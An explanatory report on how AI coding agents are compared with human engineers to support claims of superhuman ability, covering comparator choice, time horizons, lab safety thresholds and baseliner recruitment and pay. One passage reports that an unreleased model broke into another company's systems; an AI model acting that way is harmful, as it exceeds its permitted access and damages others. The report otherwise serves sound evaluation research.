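# Comparing AI coding agents with top human engineers to certify superhuman ability

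## What a claim of superhuman coding compares

A claim that an AI system is superhuman at coding rests on a comparison in which the system and people attempt the same programming work and somebody judges who did better. The result can depend entirely on which people are chosen. Suppose the task is to add a new payment method to an online shop's software, with a set of tests that must pass at the end. A typical contractor finishes in ten hours and a top engineer in two. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can edit files, run commands and check its own results, finishes in three. The agent is more than three times as fast as the contractor but takes 50% longer than the engineer. Its developer could call it superhuman by comparing it with the contractor, and a sceptic could deny that by comparing it with the engineer.

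A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the tasks that the agent also attempts. A baseliner is a person who attempts the tasks so that researchers can record a baseline. The comparator is the person or group that the AI has supposedly surpassed. The baseliners should match the comparator, but often they don't. For example, a company might time a dozen contractors and then announce that its agent beats "human engineers", a group that includes people far stronger than anyone it timed.

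The time horizon, a popular measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, has the same problem. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), an AI with an R% time horizon of T succeeds, on average, R% of the time on tasks that take humans time T. Researchers usually quote the 50% figure. The agent's own speed does not affect the horizon. The shop task therefore counts as a ten-hour task if contractors supply the timing and as a two-hour task if top engineers do. If an agent completes half of all such tasks, the same agent has a horizon of ten hours under the contractors' timing and two hours under the engineers'.

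### The five parts of a claim

A claim that an AI agent is superhuman at coding has a definite meaning only if the person making it specifies the engineers, the tasks, the conditions, the measure and the margin.

A job title doesn't define the comparison group precisely enough, because "senior engineer" means different things at different companies. Readers also need to know how the testers chose the engineers and how many took part.

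Tasks need the same care, because coding covers very different kinds of work. Lifland and colleagues laid out a series of milestones. In the first, an AI changes up to 10,000 lines in a project of up to 20,000, with clear instructions and tests supplied. A later milestone requires changing more than 20,000 lines in a project of over 500,000, and a still later one requires doing that from a vague description with no tests supplied. An agent could beat every engineer at the first milestone and still fail at the later ones.

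The result of a comparison can be reversed by its conditions, which include the time allowed, the tools, the number of tries and a person's prior knowledge of the project. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks, Lifland and colleagues report a median human score of 0.12 after two hours of effort and 0.66 after eight. An agent that scored 0.4 would beat the median human attempt under the short limit and lose under the long one. Lifland and colleagues also projected AI scores on these tasks, allowing the models 16 hours and best-of-k (making k attempts and keeping the best-scoring one), while the human baselines ran to eight hours.

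The measure may be speed, quality or cost, and an agent can beat a human on one but not another. Suppose the agent's three hours on the shop task use $900 of computing, and the contractor charges $60 an hour, or $600 in total. The agent is faster but costs $300 more. Its work may also be worse if the code passes the tests but the shop's own engineers refuse to maintain it.

The remaining part of the comparison is the margin, which is how large a lead has to be and how sure the testers must be that it is real. If the agent had finished in an hour and fifty minutes against the top engineer's two hours, it would be about 8% quicker on a single task, and the engineer may have been slower than usual that day.

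### Two milestones with different tests

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI development with *Timelines Forecast* as its supporting forecast, contains the best-known attempt to specify all this in one definition. Its milestone, the superhuman coder, is loosely an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average complete coding tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer.

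For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 agents. If the work divided perfectly among them, which real work never does, they would match 180,000 copies of the company's best engineer, or 900 for each engineer it employs. One such agent would need to finish the shop task in four minutes, so the three-hour agent that easily beat the contractor is 45 times too slow.

Speed here means elapsed time per task, regardless of how fast the agent "thinks". Coding means carrying out experiments, though people may still choose which ones to run. Lifland and colleagues also require that the system can do tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise, which makes it harder to decide whom to compare it with. A company's best engineer is probably not its fastest person at everything. Someone who has maintained the data pipeline for three years will likely work faster on it than that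 engineer. The definition uses the best engineer as the standard for speed even though the tasks span the whole staff's expertise, and it has no rule for tasks outside that engineer's expertise.

The usual baselines do not fit this definition either. Schwarz, a FutureSearch forecaster who worked on the same forecast, pointed out in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* that METR timed its software tasks using "competent" humans, whereas the definition concerns the best human at a frontier laboratory. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six months if the best humans, with strong incentives, were timed on real work, but ten years on an extrapolation of METR's suite with METR's usual way of recruiting and timing people. The two estimates also involve different tasks, so the twentyfold gap does not reflect engineers' skill alone, and Lifland's uncertainty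 around the ten years ran from one month to 1,200 years. Still, anyone who compares a horizon on a chart with the horizon needed for superhuman coding has to know which of the two scales the chart uses.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later adopted a milestone that requires neither a timed comparison nor a search for the best engineer. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares the value of AI to the company with the value of its whole engineering staff. Agents could therefore reach the milestone through their volume of work and low price, even if the best engineer still beat any one of them on a hard problem.

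No company is likely to run the experiment, so the claim would rest on what its managers think they would do, and managers who sell AI have a stake in the answer. The superhuman coder is the more demanding milestone, but outsiders could time some of the work it requires.

Governments might use either milestone as a warning, because the engineers in the comparison build AI, and a system that outperforms them could speed up the development of its own successors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company's models need stronger safeguards, describes the danger as new capabilities and risks arriving faster than current oversight can handle, including risks to human control of the system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that automated AI research could by itself make the other threats the policy covers, such as new biological weapons, develop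 very quickly. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Superhuman coding would probably come before full automation of research, since people could still be choosing the experiments, so it has some value as an early signal. The signal is rough because, as Anthropic cautions, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A government would also get the warning earlier if it used contractors' times as the threshold than if it waited for a system to outperform the best engineer.

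### Who the comparator can be

Six comparators cover most of the claims that people make or might make.

- A competent professional, such as the contractor in the example. A win shows that an employer could hand over ordinary work of the kind tested. These are the easiest people to recruit, and the result leaves open whether the AI could contribute anything at the frontier of the field.
- A domain specialist, for instance someone who has spent years writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run fast. Beating this person is strong evidence about kernels and weak evidence about anything else.
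- A top percentile. The figure means little until the testers name the population: the 99th percentile of employed programmers and the 99th percentile of engineers at AI companies are different people. Contest rankings offer a ready-made percentile, but of contest entrants, on contest problems.
- The best engineer at an AI company. For the question of AI speeding up AI this is the most direct individual comparator, because this person does the work at issue. It is also one person, whom testers must first identify and then persuade to sit the test.
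- The best attempt on each task, whoever made it. An AI that beats this standard has outdone everything the baseliners managed collectively, one task at a time.
- A team. Large software projects are team products, and a win here would show that agents can divide up work and fit the pieces together again. Schwarz named communication between agents as the top contender for unforeseen difficulty on the way to a superhuman coder, so a string of wins over individuals would not settle it.

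The best engineer's results can differ greatly from the best attempts, though the two are easy to confuse. Here are invented times, in hours, for three engineers and an agent on three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Engineer B | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Engineer C | 6 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| Best attempt on each task | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agent | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

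Engineer A is the best individual, with a total of 12 hours. The agent takes 10 hours, so it beats engineer A, but it is slower than the best attempt on every task. Those best attempts total seven hours, a composite standard that no single engineer meets. The composite partly reflects specialisation (B may know the subject of task 2) and partly luck (C may have guessed the right fix for task 3 at once). It also gets tougher as testers recruit more people, even if the newcomers are no more skilled, because another attempt can lower the minimum time for a task but never raise it. An AI company that wants an easy win will therefore prefer to compare its agent with the best individual, and one that wants to delay the announcement can add more baseliners to the composite.

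Luck also explains why, in the RE-Bench forecast, some human attempts score above the best human's average. Lifland and colleagues put that average at roughly 1.5 across the tasks and noted that 1.5 beats only about 95% of human attempts. The percentile is calculated over attempts, some of which go unusually well or fall on tasks where high scores come easily. An agent scoring 1.5 would therefore match the best human even though many individual human results were higher. The 1.5 is an estimate, because nobody had tested one top engineer on all the tasks often enough to measure that average.

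### Comparators in published thresholds

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) gives the most explicit percentile scale, ranking systems against adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and only a system that outperforms all humans is "Superhuman". On that scale, the three-hour agent could be an Expert, perhaps a Virtuoso, but it is not Superhuman at the job as long as one engineer can do it in two hours.

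AI companies use different thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, compares AI with a whole team. Its threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, defined as within a factor of five. This covers a wider range of work than the superhuman coder definition, because research scientists also decide what to try, but the AI need not be cheap or 30 times as fast. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities advance at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible reason for much of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. This second condition compares AI progress with its own past pace and doesn't require testing AI against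 engineers.

A year earlier, the company used a very different comparator. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the March 2025 version had one threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy. A reader who sees only that a model is "below Anthropic's research threshold" therefore has to check the policy version to know whether the model fell short of replacing a junior researcher or the whole research staff.

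OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. This level measures how much the model helps, using a hypothetical engineer for comparison, so the model does not have to outperform anyone. Critical requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation's worth of model improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At High, OpenAI requires stronger security controls. At Critical, it is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But its definition of the Critical threshold does not specify which scientists a superhuman agent must surpass, or by how much.

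*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, similarly complains that the speed test doesn't give a working definition of a generational improvement or specify "several months". It also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself. It proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. That would be easier to check, but it would make METR's baseliners the comparison group. The two months would be how long they take, and the best engineers might need much less time for the same tasks.

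OpenAI's wording may soon change. On August 18, 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after an unreleased model broke into another company's systems and a second one, Astra, neared the critical level for hacking ability. The company's reason is that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September OpenAI was still applying the High level for self-improvement, and it reported that two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did not reach it.

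The tests behind such verdicts can use different comparators from those in the thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to resolve. Astra scored 78.05%, below the company's indicative threshold for High. The researchers are strong comparators and the work is real, but the set contains only bugs that researchers eventually resolved. The human success rate is therefore 100% by construction, and an AI can at best match it.

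In NanoGPT, another of OpenAI's tests, the agent has one chip and must cut the time needed to train a small language model. The score is the share of the starting time that the agent removes, and the human standard is a best-attempt comparator, the best existing solution, at 72.38%. OpenAI notes that success on such a small setup does not demonstrate an ability to run training at the frontier. A third test, a revised set of machine-learning competitions, reports percentile ranks, which look like the levels in Morris and colleagues' scale. However, the reference solutions behind those ranks come from an automated process that uses extra computing on each problem. A rank at the 99th percentile would therefore show how an agent compares with machine-made solutions, but not how it compares with engineers.

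## Finding top engineers and checking their skill

Comparing an agent with the best engineers requires finding such engineers, checking that they are as good as their reputations, and persuading them to take part. The natural order is to define the skill, find a pool of people who may have it, screen them, match them to tasks, and record who declined or dropped out. Mistakes usually lower the human score that the agent has to beat, for example when a strong engineer stays away or gets an unsuitable task.

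Who counts as a good recruit depends on the definition. METR researcher David Rein told Daniel Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR wanted the people one would naturally expect to do such tasks in the real world, with a reasonable amount of expertise. That describes a competent professional, which suits METR's aim of expressing task length in ordinary working time. A claim about the best engineer at an AI company needs a stricter criterion that outsiders can check, such as "an engineer whom three senior people at different AI companies independently named as one of the best at training infrastructure", rather than "world-class engineer", which leaves the choice to the recruiter.

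### Where to look

Testers who start by asking their professional contacts for recommendations hear from people who have worked with the candidates and know things a CV seldom shows, such as who can find a bug that no one else could find. But contacts can only recommend people they know, and they may want the same result as the testers.

Freelance marketplaces reach a wider pool of workers. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) hired three workers for each task on Upwork, a large marketplace, after checking that they had relevant education and were working in related jobs. Their speed and quality still varied. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology test for AI agents, also used Upwork and checked résumés for a doctorate or equivalent experience, plus at least two years of Python. A marketplace profile shows that clients have paid for someone's work, but marketplaces miss engineers who don't need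 freelance income, probably including most of the very best.

Contest rankings are closer to a direct measure of skill, because all entrants face the same problems under the same time limit. A high place is good evidence that someone solves short, self-contained problems quickly and correctly, but weak evidence of how well they work in a codebase of half a million lines, where the hard part may be finding out what to change. Many contest programmers still practise without AI help, which is an advantage because professional developers "untouched by AI" are already hard to find, as the online essay *cyborg evals* points out.

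Open-source maintainers, who review and approve changes to public software projects, have years of work that anyone can inspect. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who already knew their repositories for a study of AI and productivity, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. The problem with using such people as baseliners is that their performance may depend on what they already know about a particular project. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in one of METR's own repositories. Knowledge of the code probably explains much of that gap. A maintainer who works on a different project loses this advantage, and the public record does not show how well they would perform without it.

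If a claim compares an agent with the best engineer at an AI company, current and former staff of AI companies are the obvious people to recruit. They have passed demanding hiring rounds, and many of them do the kind of work being tested. But having worked at an AI company doesn't show that someone is a top engineer, since these companies employ both engineers who keep huge training runs going and people who rarely write code. Former employees' experience also goes out of date quickly.

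### Screening by CV and by sample task

For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a study of unnecessary work by coding agents, a recruitment firm verified that developers had at least five years' professional experience and regularly used such agents. This was a sensible screen for people reviewing agents' output, but it could not identify elite engineers because ordinary mid-career engineers also pass it.

METR put more weight on demonstrated work. HCAST, its suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, has 563 human baselines, which took more than 1,500 hours in total. METR's advert for baseliners on tasks of this kind, *Contractor Software Engineers*, did not require formal credentials. METR would judge applicants on a paid sample task that it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. The resulting pool was good but not exceptional. Kwa and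 colleagues describe skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This level of experience suits the tasks, because METR expected people with a few years in the field to be able to solve most of them.

A sample task is a fair way to find out whether applicants can do the work at all, but it is much less reliable for ranking the best of them, because luck affects each result. Suppose lasting skill accounts for half the variation in applicants' times on a qualification task, and luck for the other half. An applicant who beat the average by 60 minutes will then typically beat it by only about 30 on a similar task. If the applicant averages a 60-minute lead over two qualification tasks, the expected lead on the next one rises to about 40 minutes. The fastest of several hundred applicants on a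 single task will nearly always have been both good and lucky, so testers looking for elite engineers need several qualification tasks.

Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, uses both kinds of screen. Its 2026 advert, *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*, requires three years in machine learning, deep experience in a field such as reinforcement learning, and either a top-100 university or a job at a leading technology company on the applicant's CV. Applicants then do a work trial, attempting a research task with limited time and computing. A brilliant self-taught engineer without such a university or employer on their CV would not qualify, but would have had a chance to qualify through METR's sample task.

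METR does not present its baseliners as elite. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, one of METR's lead researchers acknowledged that top engineers, such as AI lab employees, would be faster than its baseliners. The researcher did not estimate how much faster, so the note does not show how much METR's time horizons would shrink if they were based on those engineers' times.

### Matching people to tasks

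METR assigned people to tasks by hand. Rein told Filan that it sometimes misjudged their expertise, because a person with the right general background might never have used the one tool a task depended on. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts and list insufficient expertise among the reasons for failure.

A partial mismatch is harder to notice. The same researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. Someone who uses the tools every day would save much of that time. METR calculates task lengths from successful attempts only, so it excludes failures caused by poor matching, but it still counts successes that poor matching slowed down, which raises the average task length.

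*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, recruited its human participants separately from the experts who built the test. It matched the participants' specialities to the subject of each question and published the mapping. Coding tests could publish a similar mapping, along with how recently each participating engineer had used the main tools.

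### TasteVal's stronger panel

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made one of the more determined attempts to assemble a strong panel. Their October 2026 results cover 24 people who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review, knowing only the outline of the problem. This removes some of the disadvantage that METR's baseliners had when they needed to look things up during their timed work.

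The eight AI research tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The person or model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code and runs it on a single H100, a chip for training AI models. Each Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on that chip within a 120-hour limit. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard.

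The main measure is a compute multiplier. To calculate it, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker of two runs and find when the stronger run first reached that score. If an expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They tested 20 models, with six runs per task, and averaged each model's runs.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to experts (95% interval) |
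|---|---|---|
| Best expert attempt per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |

Among these four models in their standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has intervals entirely above the experts' level. It led by much more on computing than on final quality, and its runs cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. The final score, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. The figure of 2.30 is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and converted the result into human units.

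The panel was strong by the standards of published baselines, but it was small, with 24 expert runs on eight tasks, an average of three per task. If attempts are random draws from a pool of attempts, the best of three falls on average at the pool's 75th percentile, and testers would need 99 attempts per task for the best to average the 99th. However, the comparison favoured the humans in one respect, because it set the best human attempt against an average of each model's runs.

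The run records contain some evidence about the experts' skill. The strongest expert used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely took this precaution. The experts also seem to have still been learning the rules of the test. An automated monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiment proposals in each of the best expert runs, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three-quarters of the rejected human proposals were too vague. Rejections per proposal were 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. The rejected proposals used no computing, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not treat them as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back. A practice task would have settled whether it did.

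TasteVal tests research judgment more than coding. The experts and competing models chose experiments but did not write the code for them, so the results cannot show who is the better programmer. The superhuman coder definition leaves the choice of experiments to people. The tasks also come with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had not attempted this harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

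### Writing tasks and being timed on them

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) used engineers from Toptal, a freelance network with more than 30,000 vetted experts, to write coding tasks. Thirty-nine engineers helped, and 17 of them wrote the 100 tasks in the final set. Each task writer picked a codebase they knew well and wrote a request for a change, their own solution and a program to grade other solutions. Senior engineers then checked every task. The median request is 148 words long, while the median solution changes 471 lines.

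Seven AI models attempted the set. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The task authors' own solutions score 100% by construction, as with OpenAI's research bugs, because each had to earn full marks from its author's own grader. Each author also chose the problem, knew the code beforehand and did not work under the agents' limits. The gap between the models' scores and 100% is therefore not a reliable measure of the engineers' lead. Toptal also selected the final tasks because they were hard for current models, which lowers the models' scores but doesn't show how hard the tasks would be for people.

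One of these engineers might score far above 67% or below it when working in a colleague's codebase from a 148-word request while being timed. Writing a good task requires foreseeing valid solutions unlike one's own and making sure the grader accepts them, whereas a good baseliner has to find one solution quickly in unfamiliar code. Vetting for one job doesn't guarantee skill at the other. For example, the recorded reasons for rejecting submissions include four untested solutions and one impossible task. Toptal, whose staff wrote the paper, also has a commercial interest in showing that its experts' work challenges the best models.

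Other engineers from the same network could attempt the tasks, as long as no one attempts a task they wrote. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which AI systems build business agents, had two people other than the task authors try each task. Its agent trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks. However, those people could use an AI coding assistant, so the agent was being compared with people working with AI.

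### Who says no

Elite engineers are rare, and the shortage is worst on the tasks that matter most for a superhuman claim. Rein told Filan that METR has fewer baselines for long tasks because they need people with more specialised expertise, who cost more and fail more often. Kwa and colleagues had human baselines for 148 of their 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates for the other 21. Signs of a shortage include hardest tasks with only one attempt or none, and a best score that keeps improving as testers add people. Some improvement is inevitable when only the best attempt counts, so testers should compare it with what they would expect from repeated attempts by the people they already have.

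Employers can shrink the pool further by forbidding outside work, and AI companies have reason to object when their engineers help test a rival's product. Engineers who are allowed to take outside work may still lack the time. Mercor asks for at least 20 hours a week and a confidentiality agreement, terms that favour freelancers, doctoral students and people between jobs. Testers can detect the effect by comparing how often current and former AI company staff accept invitations. If half of the former staff accept and almost none of the current staff do, the panel represents people who have left. TasteVal says its experts have "recently worked" at leading organisations, which does not separate the two groups.

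An AI company can avoid the permission problem by testing its own engineers, but their financial interests could bias the result in either direction. An engineer who holds shares may gain if the company's agent looks superhuman, and may lose if the same finding obliges the company to halt development under its safety rules. It would be a warning sign if the company's engineers scored worse, or gave up sooner, than their qualification results predict, while equally qualified people from other companies did not. With five people in each group, such a gap could easily be due to chance. It is safer to recruit from several companies, publish participants' financial interests, and not tell them which agent their scores will be compared with.

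Engineers who accept an invitation may also be weaker than those who decline. Suppose testers invite 60 engineers, of whom colleagues rate 20 as outstanding. One of the 20 accepts (5%), and so do 11 of the other 40 (27.5%). The testers could truthfully say that they drew their 12 baseliners from a list of leading engineers. Readers would need a record of the refusals to see that the outstanding engineers accepted at a much lower rate.

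Some studies do publish such counts. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), an interview study, gave applicants a programming task and two written questions, and used ChatGPT to check for AI-written answers. It capped this first stage at 500 people, found 353 qualified engineers and selected 100, of whom 76 agreed to take part. For *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI on film and video work, researchers screened about 50 candidates with a portfolio review, an interview and a calibration exercise, and accepted 20. These figures show how selective each study was, but a reader would also need the screening scores of those who refused or later dropped out to judge whether the strongest candidates stayed away.

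When the engineers who declined to take part never did a screening task, testers can compare those who accepted at once with those who accepted only after a second request or a better offer. If the reluctant group performs clearly better, the engineers who declined may well be better still, and the panel's best score is probably too low to represent the top of the profession.

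## Paying for long attempts and getting full effort

Even a strong engineer may not make a full effort. Eight hours on an unfamiliar problem is hard work, nobody will use the code afterwards, and an engineer who stops early may lose very little. The pay has to attract people who already have good jobs and give them a reason to keep going when the problem gets difficult. Otherwise an agent may beat a human score that the same engineers could have improved with more effort.

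### What researchers have paid

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR paid its HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. RE-Bench used the same pool of people and the same incentives. METR's advert offered the top of that range, $100 an hour with up to $150 in bonuses, and possibly more for very skilled people. METR told applicants it had recently raised the rate.

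METR has also paid open-source developers by the hour in its studies of how AI affects their productivity. The rate was $150 in early 2025 and $50 in the follow-up that began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). The research experts in TasteVal earned an average of $119 an hour. The last column below converts each rate to annual pay for 2,000 hours of work.

| Work | Hourly pay | Equivalent annual pay |
|---|---|---|
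| HCAST and RE-Bench baselines | $50–100, plus $25–150 in bonuses | $100,000–200,000 before bonuses |
| METR developer study, early 2025 | $150 | $300,000 |
| METR developer study, late 2025 | $50 | $100,000 |
| TasteVal | $119 on average | $238,000 |

Senior engineers at the leading AI companies can earn far more than this once their shares are counted. Someone whose salary and shares come to $1 million a year earns $500 an hour, twice the maximum in METR's advert, including all bonuses. Some would accept less because the problem interests them or because they think the measurement matters, but a study offering $100 an hour will mostly attract applicants who consider that good pay.

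### What each payment scheme rewards

An hourly wage lets an engineer work through a hard part of a task without losing money, but it also pays slow workers more. The developers in METR's early-2025 study reported their own hours and were paid more if they reported more. That probably did little harm, because the study compared tasks done with AI to tasks done without it, and the temptation to inflate hours was the same for both. A human baseline measures the hours directly, so an engineer who stretches a six-hour job to eight makes the task look a third longer.

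A fixed fee rewards engineers for finishing quickly. A $1,600 fee works out to $200 an hour for someone who spends eight hours on the task and $400 an hour for someone who spends four. If any submission earns the fee, engineers profit most by handing in poor work and leaving. If only successful submissions earn it, engineers risk working for nothing, and those who can choose their tasks will pick easy ones.

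A bonus for success encourages people to persist only while they think success is likely. A bonus for speed discourages padding, and Tadepalli reports that METR describes its bonuses as pushing task times towards a lower bound. Such times are useful if the claim concerns the fastest engineers, but a speed bonus also rewards people for skipping checks. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, people on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit, so a speed bonus on tasks that short partly rewards careless reading.

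A prize for rank gives the likely winners a strong reason to try and everyone else almost none. It also encourages gambles, because an engineer who needs the top score to earn anything should choose a risky method that usually fails over a dependable one that would finish third. That may suit testers who keep only the best attempt on each task, but it lowers the average score.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, uses a scheme designed to limit rushing. Two people do each task, and reviewers check the quality of their work before anyone earns a bonus. If neither person's work needed revision but one took more than 1.3 times as long as the other, the researchers pay a third person to do the task. The quality check would transfer well to coding, but the 1.3 rule might not. Two equally good engineers can easily differ by 30% when one happens to look in the right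 file first, so a coding study could end up hiring a third person for almost every task.

METR's advert combined several of these schemes. On top of the hourly wage, everyone who succeeded received $50 for each hour the task took baseliners on average. The fastest successful person, or the top scorer if the task had a graded score, received another $100 for each of those hours. If a task took four hours on average, success earned $200 and coming first another $400. Because the bonus used the group's average, working slowly barely increased it. With five baseliners, one person's extra hour raised the average by 12 minutes and the success bonus by $10. Tadepalli describes HCAST's success bonus as proportional to time spent. If that meant each person's own time, slow work would have raised the bonus as well as the wage.

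Under another rule in the advert, the baseliners split the bonus evenly if nobody solved a task. An engineer who decided a task was impossible for everyone could therefore expect a share without further effort.

### The 1.5-hour human horizon

Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their own baseliners with the method they use for AI models. The method fits a curve to successes and failures:

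probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The measured horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

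Kwa and colleagues reject the conclusion that AI overtook skilled professionals some time ago, even though their paper gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of around 110 minutes, 20 minutes longer than the people's. They consider the human figure artificially low and not directly comparable with the models' horizons. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and some gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption. Above all, the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or quit and move on to tasks with higher expected earnings.

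This could happen under the advert's terms. Suppose an engineer is one hour into a task that takes four hours on average, and now expects to need seven more hours, with a 30% chance of success. Continuing pays $100 an hour plus an expected success bonus of $60, which adds less than $9 an hour. A fresh four-hour task with an 80% chance of success pays the same wage plus an expected bonus of $160, or $40 an hour, and offers a better chance of the speed bonus. It would make sense for the engineer to quit the first task, and METR would record a failure.

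Enough decisions like that can lower the fitted horizon substantially. If people could solve 80% of four-hour tasks but abandoned half of them for better-paid work, they would solve only 40%. The fitted horizon would then fall below four hours, although it would have been well above four hours if they had kept working.

This is a good explanation of why the number is too low, but it doesn't establish by how much. Kwa and colleagues don't report rerunning the tasks under different pay, and the results would look much the same if people couldn't solve the long problems. The true figure for these baseliners could be anywhere between 1.5 hours and something near eight. Anyone who uses METR's data to claim that AI has or hasn't passed human engineers has to assume where in that range it falls.

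The failure counts are also less clear than they look. Kwa and colleagues give 558 baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench together, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. The count of about 460 attempts cited earlier covers HCAST alone and gives a success rate of 62%. METR also discarded attempts on tasks outside its chosen subset and attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools, so some of the attempts left out of the 286 were not failures of skill or effort. RE-Bench had no pass mark, and METR told people to get the best score they could in eight hours. For all of HCAST, Tadepalli reports that 61% of attempts succeeded and that 110 of the 189 tasks had at least one success. The other 79 tasks had no measured human time.

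Early quitting distorts two measures in opposite directions. It lowers the human success rate, which makes an AI's share of tasks solved look better by comparison. It also makes tasks look shorter than they are, because METR bases task lengths only on successful attempts, and when slower people quit, the remaining times come from faster ones. An AI that solves such a task then gets too little credit. Kwa and colleagues expect this effect to be largest on the longest tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time.

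### A task contributor's objections

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes a similar complaint, objecting that baseliners could drop tasks that were going badly, had an incentive to do so, and mostly had to stop at eight hours. A footnote compares two imaginary tasks. Completion times are spread evenly from 1 to 10 hours for the first and from 1 to 100 hours for the second. With an eight-hour limit, the successful times for both would be spread evenly from 1 to 8 hours, so both would get the same estimate, about four hours by METR's method of averaging. The true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. Only the failure rates would reveal the difference, since 78% of people would finish the first task in time and only 7% would finish the second.

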